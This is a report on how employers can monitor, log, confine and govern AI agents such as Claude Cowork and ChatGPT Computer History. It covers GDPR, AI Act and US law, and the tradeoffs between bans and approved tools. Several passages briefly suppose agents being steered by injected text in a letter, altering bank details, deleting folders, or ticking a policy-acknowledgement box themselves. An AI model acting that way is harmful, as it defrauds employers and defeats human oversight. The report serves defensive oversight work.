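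A company could adapt the idea for its managed accounts without involving the provider. Its finance application could show a new reference code each time someone opens a supplier's record, and store the code in its own log. If the code from 10:41 later appeared in a Cowork transcript, the investigator would know that this session had read that page. This would work when Claude reads the page as text, but not when it works from screenshots, which the transcript leaves out.

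The method identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it. Chocron and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional harm because a malicious operator may try to remove the canaries, but their protocol doesn't determine which kind occurred. It also doesn't cover agents that run a model on the operator's own computers, because no provider has logs of those sessions to search.

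## What may an employer record, and what must it tell employees?

Employers in the EU, the UK and the US may generally record what an agent does on a work account. In the EU and the UK, they must tell employees first, have a specific purpose for each kind of record, and collect only what that purpose requires. US federal law is much less strict, though some states, including New York, require written notice.

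### What the record reveals about the employee

Employees tell agents what they want and often why, which they rarely write down in other office software. Suppose a clerk types, "Move Thursday's meetings, I've got a scan at the hospital, and leave the reason out." The calendar's log would show that four meetings moved, but the agent's transcript would also show that she may have a health problem and doesn't want her colleagues to know.

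A screenshot captures whatever is open on the screen, such as a message from the employee's husband or a colleague's sick note. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, a guide to an earlier feature that built memories from screen captures, warns that the captures can include sensitive information and tells users not to record meetings or communications with other people without their consent. The customers, job applicants and colleagues who appear in such records also have data protection rights, although they never used the agent.

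Even a list of which agents ran can reveal employees' work patterns. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their detector's hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. A manager could use that timeline to look for late starts and long lunches, even if the company collected it for another purpose.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows workplace monitoring if the employer meets several conditions.

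The legal basis private companies usually rely on for recording employees' activity is their legitimate interest in securing their systems, which they have to weigh against employees' interests. Consent is a poor basis because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Canale and Soulis point out that public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they perform their official tasks.

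**Necessity and proportionality.** The data an employer records must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A company that only wants to find unapproved agents needs the name of the tool and the device, but not the prompts. A company investigating altered bank details may well need the prompts of people who can change them, but that doesn't justify keeping the marketing team's prompts.

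The employer has to tell employees what it collects, why, on what legal basis and for how long. A pop-up about an unapproved agent helps, but doesn't replace this general information.

If monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must first write an impact assessment of whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs one. The case for an assessment is stronger for an archive of transcripts, which contains far more about each person.

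The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so an employer needs to justify or shorten Anthropic's default six-year retention period for local transcripts.

The same law gives employers reasons to keep some records. They must protect personal data with suitable security and report a breach, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The report should describe the kinds of data involved and, where possible, roughly how many people are affected. If an agent emailed a customer list to the wrong address and the company had no record of the file, it would struggle to provide these details.

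An employer that forbids personal requests to Claude should still tell staff if it may read them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read private messages that an engineer sent from a work messaging account, which company rules didn't allow him to use for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used less intrusive means.

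### Works councils

Many European employers also have to involve employees' representatives. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces monitoring of employees' activity. It must also tell employees about any device before using it to collect information about them. In Germany, the works council can delay a monitoring system until the council and the employer agree or a conciliation board decides.

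This takes time, so an employer can't leave it until something goes wrong. If a French company started consulting its works council on the day it discovered a suspicious payment, it couldn't get the transcript of that payment, because Anthropic doesn't capture local sessions retroactively.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act adds duties for employers that use "high-risk" AI systems. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, they must keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

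High-risk uses in employment include choosing job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. Renaming invoices isn't a high-risk use, but classification also depends on what the provider intends the system for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes such uses. Read literally, this could cover many office agents, even at companies that use them only for spreadsheets.

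An employer can make an agent high-risk by using it to rank job applicants, even if the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses. The employer may then take on the provider's duties, which are much more demanding than an employer's usual ones.

The software that monitors agents needs a separate assessment. An ordinary event log doesn't infer anything, so it isn't an AI system under the Act, although the GDPR still covers it. A model that reads transcripts and flags departures from intended use is an AI system, and whether it is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat checking whether workers follow workplace rules as monitoring their behaviour. But they exclude systems used exclusively to protect property and company assets, as well as supportive tools that flag possible mistakes only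 to the worker.

An alert to the security team that an agent is deleting files is therefore probably outside the high-risk category, as long as nobody uses such alerts in appraisals. Software that gives each employee a risk score is harder to classify. The European Commission lists "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behaviour, but a vendor could argue that its scores are only for protecting company assets.

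The guidelines are a non-binding draft. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

Employers don't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, the National Law Review reports. This is the relevant date for office agents. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR or works council rights, and the amended Act still lets member states keep rules that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

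Companies that use ChatGPT for high-risk work will have to plan for the six-month rule, because OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days.

### The UK and the US

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. In its guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO (2023) tells employers to define a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means of achieving it, and explain the monitoring in a way workers can easily understand. Employers should also keep only relevant information and carry out an impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to be high-risk. The guidance covers keystrokes, messages and screenshots, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO publishes new guidance on monitoring employees*, so it applies to most records of an agent's session.

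Workers can also request the personal information their employer has collected by monitoring them. A clerk suspected of changing a supplier's bank details could ask for her Cowork transcripts and use them in her defence, although the company might first have to remove other people's data.

The main US federal law on this monitoring is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its Wiretap Act bans intercepting electronic communications unless one party consents, and employers commonly rely on a signed policy to show that employees consented. Its Stored Communications Act bans unauthorised access to stored messages, with an exception for whoever provides the service. Courts have applied this exception to employers that read email on their own systems. An employer that retrieves transcripts from its own managed account, under a policy its staff have accepted, is probably in a similarly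 strong legal position.

Opening an employee's personal account is much riskier for the employer. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York found that an employer had broken the Stored Communications Act by reading the personal email of a former employee, who had left his login details saved on a company computer. An employer that uses a saved password to open an employee's personal Claude account could face the same claim, even if the employee used the account for work.

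Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor employees' email, phone calls or internet use to tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence. The law exempts some processes that maintain or protect computer systems without targeting an individual.

The New York law requires employers to give notice of monitoring, but not to show that they need the data. An employer there can announce that it may monitor all computer use at all times. A French employer that gave the same notice would still have to justify the monitoring.

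### Three ways to record an agent

An employer could keep only metadata, store full transcripts and open them after an incident, or record employees' screens continuously. The table applies each design to a case in which a company paid £18,000 after someone changed the bank details of its supplier, Hartley. It assumes that the clerk used a managed account and that recording was on at the time.

| Question | Metadata only | Transcripts opened after an incident | Continuous screen recording |
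|---|---|---|---|
| Was an agent running when the details changed? | Yes | Yes | Only if it was visible |
| What did the clerk ask it to do? | No | Yes | Only if she typed the request on that screen |
| Did text in a letter steer the agent? | No | Often, if the agent read it as text | Only if the letter was visible |
| What did the agent send through a connector? | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Which button did it click? | No | Often only the coordinates | Yes, if the window was visible |
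| Did the clerk mean to steal? | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Recording only metadata is the easiest design to justify in Europe, and it is enough to show which teams use agents and when. Metadata still counts as personal data, and folder paths can make it more revealing than the term suggests. The main weakness of this design is that metadata can't establish whether an employee committed theft.

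The second design gives an investigator much more information, but the GDPR still applies to the locked archive. Storing a transcript counts as processing even if nobody reads it, so the employer still needs a legal basis, a notice and a time limit. The employer should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, who can approve opening a transcript and how much of it they may read. For example, the employer could require approval from both security and human resources, and limit the search to the clerk's sessions on the day of the change.

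This design can't reveal misuse that nobody suspects. If a salesman has an agent copy the client list and no one notices, no one opens the transcript. The design also rules out reading a random sample of sessions to estimate how often agents depart from intended use, because most of those sessions involve no incident. A company that wants such a sample should treat it as a separate purpose, tell employees about it and remove names before reviewers read the transcripts.

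Continuous screen recording is the hardest kind of recording to defend in Europe. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive, according to Canale and Soulis. Employers have more freedom in the US, but a recording with sound could capture a video call, and some states, such as California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded.

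Screen recording is also a poor way to monitor an agent. Little of what Cowork does through connectors or in the cloud appears on the employee's screen, so the employer could record hours of an employee's private messages and still have no record of an email that Claude sent. Recording only while an agent controls the screen would be much easier to justify, and it would supply the screenshots that providers' transcripts leave out.

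A reasonable compromise for most European employers would be to record metadata for everyone and keep locked transcripts only for employees who can move money or export sensitive data. They could then investigate the most serious incidents without keeping everything that every employee types.

### ChatGPT's Computer History

Computer History, which OpenAI launched on 13 August 2026, records desktop activity for the employee's own use. It lets ChatGPT and Codex answer questions such as "What was I working on before lunch?" It replaced Chronicle and records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps on a Mac instead of taking screenshots (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*).

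The feature is off by default. On business plans, an administrator has to grant access before an employee can choose to turn it on. Enterprise administrators can grant access by role. Employees can pause the recording, choose which apps and websites it covers, and delete entries. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland, but a week later it extended the feature to Enterprise customers there, who also need an administrator to grant access and the employee to turn it on.

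The record can be large even without screenshots. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* describes tests in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds. The raw events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, while an AI model turns them into summaries. An example in *Computer History* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, lists the file a programmer edited, the function he worked on, the time he spent (about 22 minutes) and the web page he visited next.

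An employee's decision to turn on the feature doesn't give the employer permission to read the summaries. But the Mac stores them as unencrypted text that any program running under the employee's account can open, so an employer that manages the laptop could probably copy them. Copying them would be monitoring, and a European employer would need its own purpose, legal basis and notice for it. The employee can't agree on other people's behalf either. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises users to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed.

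Computer History would also be weak evidence in the Hartley case. The supplier asks for its money ten days after the change, when the raw events are already gone. The summaries describe typing in general terms, so they probably wouldn't include the new account number. A dishonest clerk could also have paused the recording or deleted the entry.

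## Which measures give organisations a better view, and what do they cost?

An approved agent with logging turned on gives an employer the best view of what agents do, but only for the employees who use it. Bans, confinement and notices to users each help with a different gap. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these steps changes what employees do, so the case for them rests mostly on arguments, product documentation and models with assumed numbers.

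| Measure | What becomes easier to see | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit agents | Breaches on company laptops, because any agent there is unapproved | Use on private devices and personal accounts | Work that agents would have done |
| Approve one agent and record it | Requests, tool calls and approvals | Other agents, and much of what happens on the screen | Licences, set-up and an archive of sensitive records |
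| Confine the agent | Which actions were the agent's | Whatever it does outside the confined area | Extra machines or accounts, and less convenience |
| Inform users | Who has seen the rules | What the agent does | Interruptions |

### Prohibiting agents

A ban makes most sense while a product leaves no usable records. That was Syracuse University's main reason for keeping Cowork off in February 2026, and it gave five other reasons. Session histories on users' laptops could last indefinitely or disappear when somebody wiped the machine. The university worried about prompt injection and about users connecting folders of student records. Cowork was also still a preview, and its only control was one switch for the whole university.

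Syracuse has since lifted its ban. In an email of 6 August, Syracuse University (2026) told faculty and staff that they could now use Cowork, and its *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available* explains that people can request access after watching a training video. The announcement doesn't mention better records. By then Cowork had left preview, and Anthropic had given Enterprise customers roles that let them turn it on for chosen groups. Transcripts became generally available on 26 August, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a security company. That was about three weeks after Syracuse lifted its ban, though Anthropic may already have been offering transcripts in beta.

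Syracuse University now handles some of the remaining risks with instructions to users. Its *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* forbids putting university data into personal Claude accounts. It also tells users not to let the Chrome extension work in systems full of student records or personnel files, because the extension acts on live systems "under your login".

Syracuse's original ban covered only accounts under its own contract. Anyone with a personal subscription and a private laptop could still run Cowork. To block other accounts too, an employer can use what Anthropic calls tenant restrictions. The employer's web proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic and adds the identifier of the employer's Claude organisation, and Anthropic then refuses any of those requests that come from accounts outside that organisation. Harmonic Security considers administrators' settings "a suggestion, not a control"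 unless tenant restrictions are in place, because an employee can switch to a personal account on the same machine.

Tenant restrictions work on Enterprise plans but not on Team plans. They cover the website, the desktop app and developer keys, but the documented coverage doesn't include phone apps or the Chrome extension. Anthropic offers a separate Chrome policy that limits which organisation's accounts can use the extension. Neither measure affects a private phone on a mobile network or another company's agent.

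Gartner has recommended limiting Microsoft's agents rather than banning them. In January, Wilson and colleagues advised testing Copilot's computer use cautiously, but that advice is now dated because Microsoft made computer use in Copilot Studio generally available on 13 May, according to Digital Applied (2026). In June, Gartner's *Copilot Cowork’s Consumption Shift Demands New Governance and Usage Discipline* (2026) covered a different Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, which had just become generally available with usage-based charges. Gartner advised companies to limit use of early-access "Frontier" features before making longer-term decisions about access, cost and governance.

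### Do bans push employees to personal accounts?

Bans probably push some employees to personal accounts, but the evidence is weak. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about critical infrastructure, cites several works for the claim that restrictive rules can encourage informal use of AI. Canale and Soulis similarly expect blocking to move use to personal devices and web interfaces, where the company would lose even its partial view of it.

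In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. This is good evidence that rules alone don't stop employees from using AI in prohibited ways. It doesn't show that bans made them hide their use, because employees may also keep quiet about AI where it is allowed, for example to take credit for the work.

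Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, report that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline level. This result comes from a model, not from companies that tried a ban. The model has five levels of governance and counts how many of seven kinds of security tool a company uses at each level. One kind checks outgoing data for confidential material, for example, and another blocks websites. If *T* is the share of the seven in use and *G₀* is the initial gap in protection, the remaining gap is:

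*G = G₀ × (1 − 0.9T)*

At the prohibition level, the company has a written ban and none of the seven tools, so *T* = 0 and the gap stays at *G₀*. With three tools, the gap shrinks by 39%, and with all seven, it shrinks by 90%.

The model can't show that bans fail, because it defines prohibition as a ban that nothing enforces. A company that also blocked AI websites at its web gateway would have one of the seven tools, and its gap under the formula would be 13% smaller. The model also leaves out employees moving to personal accounts. Bello and Hastings describe it as showing the direction of an effect, not its measured size, and 0.9 is one of their assumptions.

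### Approving an agent and switching on its records

The argument for an approved agent is that employees with a good tool at work have less reason to bring their own, and the employer gets records it couldn't get from a personal account. Much depends on the settings, and Anthropic's defaults prioritise use over record-keeping. The table shows these defaults for organisations that haven't turned on Anthropic's settings for health data.

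| Setting | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork | On | On |
| Cowork in Anthropic's cloud | On | Off |
| Browser inside the Claude app | On | On |
| Claude's Chrome extension | On | On |
| Importing cookies from another browser | On | On |
| Screen control | Off | Off |
| Users may choose automatic approval | On | On |
| Users may permanently approve changes through a connector | Off | Off |
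| Session transcripts of local work | Not available | Off |
| Event stream | Off | Off |

On a new Enterprise plan, employees can therefore start using Cowork before the company records anything beyond usage statistics. A company can avoid this by turning Cowork off, turning on the Compliance API and the event stream, checking the records of a test task, and only then turning Cowork on for everyone. Harmonic Security advises turning on the Compliance API even if Cowork stays off.

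Defaults also change. According to Harmonic Security, both browser features were turned on by default on 10 September for Enterprise customers that hadn't already disabled them. A security team that checked its settings in August could have been wrong about them a month later. A role with "All capabilities" also automatically gains each new feature that Anthropic releases.

Anthropic's controls can limit both who uses an agent and what it does. Enterprise customers can give Cowork to particular groups, but Team customers can only turn it on or off for everyone. Anthropic says one list of allowed and blocked websites applies to both the Chrome extension and the app's own browser, and recommends that companies start with a short list of allowed sites. If an employee types a blocked address into the app's browser, the page still opens, but Claude can't act on it. Administrators can also let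 a connector read data but not change it.

Anthropic warns that its network restrictions don't apply to web search, to web pages that Claude fetches through its own servers, or to MCP servers, including the Chrome extension. Claude can therefore still reach the web when an administrator has blocked network access for Cowork's code.

OpenAI lets administrators set rules for individual desktop applications, according to its *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. A policy can allow or block all applications by default and then list exceptions, either for the whole workspace or one group. On Windows, a rule identifies an ordinary program by its verified publisher and product details, so renaming a blocked program shouldn't get around the rule. Website rules work much the same way, with separate permissions for uploads and downloads. For example, a company could let Codex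 read a supplier's portal but not upload files to it.

Employees can't override these restrictions by approving an action. Administrators can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals and decide whether a website approval lasts for one request or a whole conversation. If an administrator leaves a setting as "Not configured", it takes its value from another policy or from the product default. OpenAI's guide doesn't list these defaults, so it is safer to set each one explicitly.

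If a group's policy has the option "Stops after match", Codex skips every policy below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. A policy meant to relax one rule for the finance team could therefore remove several others. A company's ban on Codex working on locked Macs stops employees from enabling the feature but doesn't turn it off for those who have already enabled it.

An approved rollout also takes a fair amount of staff time. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* calls for the account's Primary Owner, administrators for web domains and logins, an owner for each connected data source, and someone to manage devices if the company installs the app centrally. It also recommends two or three "champions" in each department to help their colleagues, so a company with ten departments would need 20 to 30. The company has to configure the new roles before switching users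 to them, because otherwise everyone loses all permissions, and the product has no undo button.

This approach doesn't reveal agents that employees run elsewhere, and providers' records have gaps, such as missing screenshots. No published study appears to show how many employees give up personal accounts once they have an approved agent. A company could still reasonably choose this approach for the records alone, because they are useful for every session on a managed account.

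### Confining the agent

A company can give an agent its own machine, such as a virtual desktop that nobody else uses. That machine's process log then mostly records what the agent did. If the employee copies in only the files needed for a task, an agent that deletes the wrong folder deletes only copies. The company has to pay for the machine, and the employee has to move files back and forth. A separate machine also does little to protect online services. If the employee signs in to the finance application there, a change the agent makes to a supplier's bank details takes effect just as it would from the employee's laptop.

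Cowork's cloud sessions provide a separate machine that the employer doesn't have to set up. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session runs in a temporary sandbox that can't reach the company's private network by default, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. But the employer depends on Anthropic for records of what happens in the sandbox. The separation is also incomplete, because a cloud session can use the browser and any folders the employee has connected while the Claude app is open on the employee's laptop.

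Local sessions are only partly confined to the virtual machine, because Claude reads and edits files, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers outside it. Anthropic lets companies install an EDR sensor inside the virtual machine, a feature still in beta, but this activity outside it limits the sensor's value.

| What Claude does | Could the sensor inside the virtual machine record it? |
|---|---|
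| Runs a script to rename forty files | Yes |
| Edits a contract with its file tool | No |
| Fills in a form in Chrome | No |
| Clicks in a desktop program | No |
| Does any of this in a cloud session | No |

The laptop's ordinary sensor may record some of the local activity that the inner sensor misses, but it would probably show only that Claude or Chrome changed a file or opened a connection. A company needs both sensors to follow a local session, and neither covers cloud sessions. Nobody appears to have published a test of the inner sensor.

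Keeping all conversation data from Anthropic can make an investigation harder. Harmonic Security notes that a company can do this by running Cowork through its own account with a cloud provider such as Amazon. The company then gets neither the Compliance API nor Anthropic's usage analytics, and would have to rely on records from other sources.

### Giving the agent its own identity

A separate login lets a company tell an agent's actions from its user's without comparing their behaviour. Suppose a clerk signs in to the finance application as "m.jones" and her agent signs in as "m.jones-agent". If a supplier's bank details change, the log shows which account changed them. The company can also let the agent's account draft such changes but not save them, and can suspend that account without locking out the clerk.

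Each employee's agent needs its own account for this to work well. If fifty clerks' agents share one account called "ai-service", the log shows that an agent made a change but not whose agent it was. The version of Claude for the messaging service Slack has a similar problem. According to Harmonic Security, it acts in channels through its own service accounts, and the most authoritative record is the log of each service it connects to. An investigator can see in that log that Claude changed a customer's record, but may have to search Slack to find out who asked for the change.

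Giving an agent such as Cowork a separate identity is awkward, because the agent is useful largely because it works where the employee has already signed in. Its connectors also usually act through the employee's account, since each user links their own. Anthropic lets users import cookies into the app's browser so that websites open already signed in.

A company could turn off cookie import and have employees sign in to the app's browser with their agents' accounts, while keeping their own accounts in Chrome. Web application logs would then distinguish the agents' activity from the employees', unless an employee used their own account in both browsers. The company would also have more accounts to manage. If 400 employees each needed an agent account in five applications, it would have to create 2,000 accounts, possibly pay for them, and close them as employees left.

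Giving an agent a separate identity is harder in desktop programs, because an agent that clicks in Excel works inside the employee's own Windows or Mac session. An agent with its own account on the computer couldn't use the windows the employee has open, and those are often what she wanted help with. For most companies, separate identities are probably worth the trouble only in a few applications where a wrong entry could be expensive, such as payments and payroll.

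### Informing employees without blocking

Canale and Soulis argue that most people who run unapproved agents mean well and may not know their employer has a policy. Their program, Agent Detector, therefore shows the employee a notice when it finds an unapproved agent. The notice lists the agents found and includes the company's own text, a link to its AI policy and a contact address. The window has no close button, and the employee has to tick a box before its only button works.

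The program records who acknowledged the notice and which version they saw. This helps a company show that it told employees about the rules, which it can't do if it only collects a list of agents silently. But the record doesn't prove that an employee read the notice. Any program running under the employee's account can write the same entry, and an agent that controls the screen could in principle tick the box itself.

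The notice returns at every hourly scan until the agent is gone, even if the employee has acknowledged it. If 300 employees have an unapproved agent, that is about 2,400 notices in an eight-hour day. At ten seconds each, they would take less than seven hours of working time in total, which is little across 300 people. The greater risk is that employees stop reading them. A false alarm is also worse than one in an ordinary security log, because it interrupts somebody who has done nothing wrong. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent trial first, so that the company can correct its list of approved tools. European employers would still have to tell staff about the monitoring beforehand.

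The notice doesn't show what an agent does, and it can't reach users whose agents the program misses. Canale and Soulis tested how well the program detects agents, but not whether the notice leads anyone to remove one. The field study they propose would run silently, so it wouldn't measure that either.

### How quickly would unapproved tools pile up?

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to explain why companies need to find unapproved agents. The model counts the "artifacts" that agents leave behind, such as scripts, automations and MCP servers. Some artifacts, such as an automation that calls an AI model, can create more artifacts without a person's help.

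In their illustration, each employee who uses an unapproved agent creates 0.5 artifacts a month, and existing artifacts add another 10% to the stock. The company retires a share *d* each month, either because someone removes the artifacts or because employees abandon them. Once every employee uses an unapproved agent, the number of artifacts per employee, *X*, changes as follows:

*next month's X = X + 0.5 + 0.10X − dX*

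If the company retires 5% a month, existing artifacts multiply faster than it removes them, and the stock grows without limit. If it retires 15%, the stock stops growing when additions equal removals:

*0.5 + 0.10X = 0.15X, so X = 10*

At a company with 1,000 employees, that would be 10,000 artifacts, and staff would have to retire or abandon 1,500 every month to keep the number steady. The same formula gives the steady number for other rates.

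| Share retired each month | Artifacts per employee in the long run |
|---|---|
| 5% | No limit |
| 12% | 25 |
| 15% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 60% | 1 |

The last row matches the level in Canale and Soulis's illustration for ordinary unapproved software, without agents. Since a company is unlikely to retire 60% of its artifacts each month, they conclude that it would also need to slow their creation, for example by offering approved tools or restricting MCP servers. If employees created 0.25 artifacts a month instead of 0.5, each limit in the table would halve.

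Canale and Soulis chose all of these values to illustrate the model rather than measuring them, and they know of no measurement of how often artifacts create further artifacts. The result depends heavily on that rate. If it were zero instead of 10%, a company that retired only 5% a month would also level off at ten artifacts per employee, rather than accumulating them without limit. The model also leaves out practical constraints, such as the number of tasks worth automating.

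The notice would reduce the stock only if employees responded by removing some of it. Agent Detector can find an MCP server or a script that calls a model, but it wouldn't normally flag an ordinary script that an agent wrote to rename invoices. A company could therefore become very good at finding agents and still have little idea how many agent-written scripts were running.

### Testing a measure during the rollout

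A company can learn how a measure affects its own staff by introducing it in stages. For example, a company with 20 departments could give the approved agent to ten of them first, chosen at random, and three months later compare the share of laptops with an unapproved agent in the two groups. This would cost little extra, because large companies usually start with a pilot anyway. The main difference from a usual pilot is that the departments are chosen at random instead of starting with the keenest.

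The same comparison would be misleading for a ban. If employees moved their agents to private laptops and phones, the company would find fewer on its own machines, and the ban would look like a success. The company would also need to survey both groups anonymously about work done with agents on any device.
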